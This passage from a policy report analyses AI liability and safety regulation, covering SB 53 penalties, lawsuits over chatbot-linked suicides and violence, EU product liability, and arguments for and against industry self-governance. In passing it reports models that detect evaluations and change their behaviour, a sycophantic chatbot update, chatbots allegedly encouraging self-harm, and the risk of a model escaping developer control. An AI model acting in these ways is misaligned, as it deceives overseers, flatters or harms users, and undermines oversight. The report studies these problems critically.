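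| RAISE Act: $3 million for a repeat violation | About 23 minutes | $600,000 |
| EU: 3% of turnover, or $2.1 billion | About 11 days | $420 million |

The EU figure is too high for a fine imposed this year, because the limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year, when OpenAI earned much less. The lower limit is still far above any penalty in SB 53.

SB 53's maximum fine may be enough to enforce some duties. OpenAI gains little money by leaving risk tiers out of a system card, so a modest fine and an embarrassing court case could persuade it to publish them. A duty that delays a release would need a much larger fine. If launching a new model a week early raised OpenAI's revenue for that week by only 1%, it would gain about $13 million. At a 20% chance of being penalised, the fine would have to exceed $67 million to outweigh that gain.

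These sums could change depending on how a court counts violations, which nobody has yet tested. If it counted each missing tier in the Midas Project's September complaint separately, four risks for each of three releases would make 12 violations, with a maximum penalty of $12 million.

The maximum penalty in California's lawsuit also depends on how the court counts violations, because the state's consumer law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If it found that each defendant had misled one million Californians and counted each person, the maximum would be $5 billion. Courts rarely impose the maximum when the count is that large, but California judges have counted hundreds of thousands of violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson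 & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI could therefore owe far more under the consumer law than under an AI law that allows $1 million per violation.

Fines are also only part of the deterrent. A lawsuit takes up executives' time, worries customers and forces a company to hand over internal documents. It could also make a stock-market listing harder, which matters to OpenAI now. But most of these effects depend on someone bringing a case, and a larger maximum fine would do little if the attorney general never learned of the breach. California could make breaches more likely to be discovered by giving an inspector access to the records companies already have to keep, including the unredacted versions of their safety documents.

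## Whether injured people can win damages

Any civil penalties that California wins from OpenAI will go to public funds. People hurt by a chatbot cannot sue under SB 53, so they have to bring their own claims under older law. Dozens have done so since 2024, mostly over suicides, delusions and violence. In a more unusual case, a couple blame their daughter's death on a schedule ChatGPT designed for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). By early December 2026 no jury appears to have decided such a case against a frontier AI company, so the main legal questions are still open.

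### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury the law compensates. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under this formula, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. It prevents an average of $5 million of harm a year, so a careful firm would install it. Nobody knows these probabilities well for an AI model, and the best evidence of what the company knew is in its own files.

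Under strict product liability, a claimant must show that the company supplied a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the injury, but needn't show that the company was careless. The chatbot cases mostly allege defective design or missing warnings. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, which helps a family without access to the company's internal information.

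But strict liability covers products, not services. The maker of a faulty pacemaker can be liable even if it was careful, while a doctor who gives bad advice is liable only for negligence. A chatbot resembles both. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post. Rulings on social media have been mixed, however. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two from 2023. A California state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service", while a federal judge in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed feature was a product.

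The defect is also hard to identify. Amodei wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses one word over another, so a lawyer can't point to the faulty line of code. But it may be enough to point to a design decision, such as letting a conversation about suicide continue. A company's own repairs can also show that a safer design was possible, as when OpenAI replaced its flattering GPT-4o update within days. California courts let a strict-liability claimant use a later repair as evidence of a defect, but federal courts generally don't, partly to avoid discouraging repairs.

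### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The app lets people talk to AI-generated characters that imitate human behaviour. She claims that her son became addicted to the app, that his mental health declined significantly, and that he died less than a year after he started using it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

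Character Technologies compared Garcia's case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces the company's main arguments that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive the chatbot's speech, that the app is a service, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty the company owed.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' free-speech rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned faults in the app itself, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety*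 (2026) gives default settings and missing safeguards as examples of design.

The distinction between a design defect and an expression of an idea works well for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to what a chatbot writes, because training shapes the chatbot's words. If a company trains a model to agree with people and the model agrees with a despairing child, a lawyer could describe the reply as either one.

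Conway also kept Google and the founders in the case. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, says she sufficiently alleged that Google gave the app significant help and knew of its dangers. The decision could matter to frontier companies that invest in smaller developers or supply them with technology.

At this stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow the claim. Judge Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms.

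The settlement spared Garcia a trial, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused her son's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it. The public also lost the chance to see the companies' internal documents at trial. A company that expects to lose has a good reason to settle before a court sets a precedent, although companies also settle weak claims to avoid the expense and publicity.

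### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this helps show that a safer design was feasible.

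Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so the family could still win on negligence if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Metz reported for Bloomberg.

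The argument about terms of use looks weak, since teenagers predictably ignore such terms and misuse usually excuses a product's maker only if it was unforeseeable. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious problem for the family, who must show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in his death even though he was already at risk. Courts have also often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though less readily when the defendant could foresee it. OpenAI will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable if its systems did flag hundreds of messages.

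A jury could also find both sides at fault. California reduces damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault, so a family that proved a $10 million loss but was 40% at fault would receive $6 million.

A judge coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026, and California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. In August Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the claimants' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings.

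Readers should check what a judge decided before treating a headline as a victory. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) covers an April ruling in a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The judge decided only that the man's estate could continue its lawsuit alongside a separate one for his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

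Verdicts against social media companies are more encouraging for the families. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found prominent companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

### When a user harms somebody else

A claim is harder to win if a chatbot user attacked another person. The victim may never have used the product, and the company can blame the attacker. American law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime.

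The exception most relevant to chatbots comes from psychotherapy. In 1976 California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI, alleging a similar failure to protect people. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months before the February 2026 shooting. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and the attacker opened another.

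The victims allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon denied that public relations or politics played any part. OpenAI also rejected the comparison with therapists (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

OpenAI has a point, because a therapist has relatively few patients and knows them. A company that had to report every alarming conversation could send the police to thousands of novelists and angry teenagers who posed no threat. But a court could impose a narrower duty that applied only after trained staff had reviewed an account and concluded that the threat was credible. Whether staff did so here is a question of fact that OpenAI's internal records should help to settle.

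OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven of these lawsuits so that they can be heard in British Columbia, where the attack happened and most of the witnesses live. Moving the cases there could also save OpenAI money, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at roughly half a million Canadian dollars.

In three Florida lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The argument is strong if ChatGPT only gave facts that anyone could find in a library, and much weaker if it encouraged an attack. The claimants amended their complaints, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

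### Europe's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles much of the argument over whether AI is a product or a service by treating software, including AI, as a product, even when people use it over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. A substantial update can count as a new product, so a chatbot released before that date may still come under the new rules.

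Claimants must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It cannot exclude liability by contract, and it owes the victim the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm.

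The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. An AI company might use this defence for a kind of behaviour nobody had seen before, but it could hardly do so for flattery, which OpenAI's staff had discussed before the 2025 update.

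Chatbot advice may still be hard to classify, because the directive says that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper once told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also information. The claimant would reply that software generated the advice, and this reading seems better because the directive expressly covers AI systems.

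The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people bring claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI rather than make it. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a screening program could have benefited, even without a physical injury. In 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such applicants must now rely mainly on national law, which varies between countries. People with physical injuries lost less, because the Product Liability Directive gives them similar help.

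### Whether liability makes companies careful

Supporters of liability argue that a company that has to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, so lawmakers do not need to know which filter or test works best or update the rules for each new model. Ross Anderson's example of cash machines supports this argument, since American banks that had to bear disputed losses suffered less fraud than British banks that didn't. Strict liability should also make a company consider whether to release a model at all, whereas a company liable only for negligence can ignore the harm that remains after it has taken reasonable care.

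The incentive weakens when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion and each possible accident has a 1% chance of happening:

| | $10 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost to society | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Average cost to the firm | $100 million | $100 million |

Either accident would bankrupt the firm, so it has no more financial reason to avoid the larger one than the smaller one. It would pay up to $100 million to eliminate either risk, although eliminating the larger one is worth $1 billion to society. The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion, but much of that value depends on investors' confidence, which would vanish after a catastrophe.

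Compulsory insurance could make more money available to injured people. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together, these provide about $16 billion, but the law also limits the operators' liability above that amount. An insurer that could estimate the risk might inspect an AI company's safeguards before setting a price. Some insurers have instead tried to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

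The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose the same carelessness causes 100 accidents of $10 million each for every $100 billion catastrophe, and the firm could pay only $10 billion of the damages from the catastrophe. Adding $900 million to the damages for each smaller accident would cover the remaining $90 billion. However, nobody knows the true ratio of small accidents to catastrophes. The extra damages in this example would also be 90 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards far above nine times the harm are constitutional.

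Liability also fails if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. A criminal might use several models to plan a cyberattack, or run a downloaded model on his own computer without leaving records with the developer. A victim who can't identify the model can sue only the criminal.

Small developers may also withdraw useful products because one lawsuit could ruin them. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines led several American manufacturers to stop making the vaccines. In 1986, Congress created a compensation fund, later financed by a tax on each dose, and made it harder to sue the manufacturers. But regulators checked the safety of vaccines before release, so manufacturers still faced oversight after Congress limited their liability.

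### Bills to widen or limit liability

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that somebody else was at fault.

In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law, let people injured by them sue the developers in federal court, and stop developers from using contracts to waive those rights. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and its limits, and the protection would not cover reckless or wilful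 misconduct. Lummis reasons that doctors should check the advice they use. But a doctor can't easily check a model for a fault that its developer has not found.

Of the two leading frontier companies, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, in 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would protect a frontier developer from liability if its model contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would have to publish its safety plans and reports, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless would therefore be liable for a small accident but not for a catastrophe. This would worsen the limited-assets problem, because even a company rich enough to pay for the larger harm would have no financial reason to prevent it.

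## Weighing the companies' defence of self-governance

When AI companies oppose a liability bill or a safety law, they usually make a few general arguments for governing themselves. They say that they know their models better than officials do, that fixed rules soon go out of date, and that the science of testing is too young for compulsory standards. They also argue that a company that slowed down alone would lose to careless rivals, that regulation protects big firms from small ones, and that delay keeps useful products from people who need them.

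By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies no longer claimed that self-governance was enough. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The arguments for self-governance still matter because opponents of regulation use them against any binding rule, and companies use them to keep such rules narrow.

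### Expertise and pace

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why he used to favour light rules. Regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, and the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Congress can take several years to act, and in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei thinks a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers, so Anthropic asked for transparency first.

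Fixed rules can even make things less safe. The magazine Regulation (1987) gave examples from American nuclear plants, where security checks delayed experts who were needed during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Welding codes also required plants to redo welds with tiny voids, even though redoing them could weaken the pipe. *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) studied how plants adopted new safety reviews after the accident. Plants with poor safety records tended to follow the rules mechanically and went on performing badly, while plants with good records tended to keep their autonomy and went on performing well. Well-run plants may simply have been better at everything, including using their freedom. But even if autonomy did help them, that is a reason to give more freedom to companies with good safety records, and little reason to give it to all companies.

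These are good arguments against a law that prescribes methods, but much weaker ones against a law that sets a goal. Britain changed its approach to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator must now write a "safety case" that identifies the main dangers of its installation and explains how it controls them, and it can't start work until the regulator accepts the document. The operator supplies the expertise and can change its methods, but the regulator can reject its plans. Goals also go out of date more slowly than methods. A rule against letting a model break into other people's computers would have made as much sense in 2023 as in 2026, although the best way to comply has changed a great deal.

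A goal-setting rule needs a regulator who can recognise a bad plan. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its scaling policy as a separate document. He worries that any company could write a document that satisfies the law without describing the company's actual practices. Officials would need access to records and staff to check this, and enough technical knowledge to understand what they saw.

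Expertise also doesn't help if managers overrule the people who have it. In 2025, OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the flattering version of ChatGPT, but managers released it anyway.

### When a test is ready to become law

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, made the most careful case for not interfering with a young science in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He argued that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades, which is too long to wait. He wanted companies to release rough safety commitments early and improve them, as they do with products. Critics should therefore worry less about a lack of rigour and look at how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them.

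This is sensible advice for a company writing its first framework, but frequent revision can weaken a framework as easily as strengthen it. Anthropic's policy would do well on Karnofsky's measure in 2026, even though the company withdrew its pause pledge that year.

Compulsory tests can outlive their usefulness. For years, European regulators measured new cars' fuel use with a laboratory test that reflected real driving less and less. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between test results and fuel use on the road grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015. Carmakers had learned to do well on the test. Regulators eventually replaced it and added checks on real roads, but this took far longer than any AI model stays in use.

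A test is ready to be compulsory if separate teams get similar results from the same model, if the results predict what the model does in use, and if a developer can't easily train the model to pass without making it safer. Tests for dangerous tendencies do badly on the last two points because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Attempts to steal a model's weights or trick its filters are better candidates, since a successful attack is hard to dispute. Some duties, such as keeping records, reporting break-ins and letting an auditor read the files, need no new science. Legislators could require these now and leave the choice of model tests to a regulator who has to review them every year.

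People who want much stricter rules also argue that the science is immature. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* cites two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who say that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that approving models one by one would let companies continue dangerous development with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, and permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellect. If the tests are too poor for a regulator to rely on, a company can't rely on them either when it decides that a model is safe to release.

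### Why a company that slows down alone may lose

The argument from competition is easier to judge as a simple game in which two companies each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the companies and exclude its effects on the public.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

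If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and only 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and only 1 by being careful. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that rushes. Rushing against a careful rival now brings 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 from being careful. Rushing against another rusher brings 0 instead of 2, which is worse than the 1 from being careful. Both companies are therefore careful, and each gets 3 without paying the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would work if companies that rushed always had to pay it. A penalty of 2 works only if a company expects to pay it more than half the times it rushes.

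The argument from competition is therefore a better excuse for one company's retreat than a reason to oppose a common rule. Anthropic could reasonably say in February 2026 that stopping alone would achieve little. But a company that believes competition leaves it no choice should want a law that also binds its rivals, because it would be better off under that law.

Companies might escape the game without a law if they were rewarded for being careful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A reward of more than 1 for being careful would change the game as effectively as a penalty. Safety frameworks did spread from one company to many, perhaps partly in this way, but the leading companies weakened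 their pause pledges one after another. The reward seems large enough to make companies publish documents, but not to make them give up a lead.

The companies also face the same choice again with every new model. A company that rushes gains 1 this time, but if its rival then stops being careful, the company that rushed gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. The prospect of that loss could keep both companies careful if each can see what the other is doing. It works less well if one round could decide the whole contest, which is a real possibility if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

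China is the hardest part of the problem, because an American law can't penalise a company that operates only there. If A faces the penalty and B doesn't, A will be careful and B will rush, leaving A with 1 and B with 4. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He wants to protect that lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off China's remote access to data centres.

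Outsiders can't easily measure the lead over China, but they can ask how much of it a particular rule would use up. Publishing a safety plan would use almost none. A 90-day wait before using a new model would use up to three months, and a long pause could use all of it. A company that opposes an audit law by citing competition with China should have to say how long the audit would delay it.

### The calls for a coordinated slowdown

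In September 2026 several chief executives said they would like to slow down if others did too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies allow embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to include authoritarian states. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support.

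AI company leaders didn't all mean the same thing by slowing down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

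A sincere company in the game would make a conditional offer. An insincere company would lose nothing by making the same offer if the condition was unlikely to be met, and there were reasons to expect it wouldn't be. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

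American law is another obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a restriction of output, which can be illegal whatever the companies' reasons. The legal risk would be lower if the companies funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but they would still have the same incentive to rush. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Self-governance is therefore least able to solve the problem its defenders emphasise most, the incentive to rush, because the companies may need the government's permission to restrain one another.

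Outsiders can still look at what a company does alone while it waits for the others. Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company also plans to try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build future ones. That is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. This fits the game, in which a careful company can give up only a little by itself. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, considers even the longer wait too short.

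Another test is whether the company supports a law that would bind everyone. In his September essay, Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to slow down, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. In his November essay, he set out five principles for such a law, including limits on training or using a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its abilities. But Anthropic's draft bill, which it had already shared with Congress, is much narrower. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

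The draft also leaves out automated AI research, one of four dangers for which Amodei in June wanted a power to block models. It would override some state laws, while Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported and that it does not attempt what the essay describes. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws. That prediction may be too harsh, since Anthropic backed transparency laws in three states and the essay is newer than the draft. Bullock also suggests that someone write the bill described in the essay and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it, which would be a fair way to settle the matter.

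### Whether rules protect the largest companies

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors. The basic economic argument is sound. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, audits and legal advice. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might support the law for that reason alone.

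Legislators can deal with much of this by exempting small firms. Anthropic's proposed framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover only makers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. In the example, the start-up would pay nothing, and a company just above the revenue threshold would pay 4% of its revenue. The spending threshold would cover a rich newcomer that had nothing to sell yet. A company approaching either threshold would have a reason to stay just below it, but legislators could reduce that incentive by phasing in the duties.

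Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A small developer could adapt a powerful model that someone else has published and remove its safeguards, without coming near either threshold. A law based on what a model can do would cover this, but small developers would have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to them. The government could pay for a basic test, and the expense would probably be smaller than the damage from exempting a dangerous model or driving a harmless company out of business.

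Unlike a testing requirement, a limit on the most advanced models would hold back the leaders first, and a start-up two years behind could keep catching up until it reached the limit. The word "cartel" fits better if the leaders agree on the limit privately and use it to keep prices high, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

The American Conservative makes a better point about who would check the companies. It says that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president. It also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite its connection to the company. Still, these ties are a good reason to let a public body choose the evaluators, which would mean more regulation rather than less.

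### The people who lose from delay

Safety rules can also cause deaths. If they delay a model that would help researchers find a cure sooner, some patients will die because of the delay, and nobody will know which ones. Amodei, who began as a biologist, says he went into AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. Delay can also leave people more exposed to cyberattacks, because the models that help attackers also help defenders find and fix weak software.

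Suppose a model would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, but also has some chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. If the company held it back for 90 days, about 25,000 people would die whom the treatments would have saved. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point (25,000 divided by 10 million). Nobody knows the true figures, but a short delay could do a great deal of good or be a terrible mistake, depending on whether the company used the time to make the model safer.

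The example probably overstates the harm of waiting. Researchers would keep the models they already had, so patients would lose only what the new model added. A new drug also typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process, according to Amodei. He thinks regulators are too slow with products developed using AI and too lenient with AI itself, and he wants drug agencies to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests and trials. Cutting one year from the regulatory process would make up for four 90-day delays.

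Defenders of rapid development often weaken their case by being vague. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* complains that people who discuss AI's risks mention its benefits only in phrases such as "curing disease". The complaint applies to companies too. A company that says a rule will cost lives should be able to name the product, estimate the delay and say who would have benefited.

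### How self-regulation worked for chemical makers

Older industries offer some evidence on whether companies can govern themselves. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and reported their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any for this by the time researchers studied the programme.

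In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used public data, gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude only that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership as cover, since outsiders could no longer easily tell serious members from the rest.

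The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. Without the comparison with non-members, the association could have presented this fall as proof that its programme worked. The same objection applies to an AI company that cites safer models as proof that voluntary commitments work, because its models might have improved without the commitments.

The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox also didn't measure accidents or injuries to workers, where the programme might have done more good.

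### Why nuclear operators did better

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes a dramatic improvement in safety and gives the institute much of the credit. The title refers to the operators' belief that a serious accident at one plant would hurt them all. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* explains that the institute used this belief by showing the chief executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst at a closed annual session.

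Rees based his account on well over 100 interviews, which can show how peer pressure worked but not what would have happened without the institute. The government had also become stricter. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters and credits the accident with bringing more regulation and enforcement. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, disputes how much safety improved and says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let significant safety problems go unrepaired for years.

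If Rees is right about the institute, its success probably depended on conditions that Responsible Care lacked. The table compares both with frontier AI in the United States.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 160 by 1996 | Fewer | A handful |
| Competition | Normal | Limited by regulation | Intense |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | The institute | Evaluators and auditors the company chooses |
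| Who can force a change | Nobody, under the programme | The regulator, which can shut a plant | No federal agency can routinely block a release |

The regulator did use its power. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Like the nuclear operators, AI companies are few and fear that one company's disaster could bring rules for everyone. But an electricity customer unhappy with the local nuclear plant usually couldn't switch to another company's, whereas a business unhappy with OpenAI can switch to Anthropic. An AI company may therefore gain from a rival's accident, which gives it less reason to help the rival avoid one.

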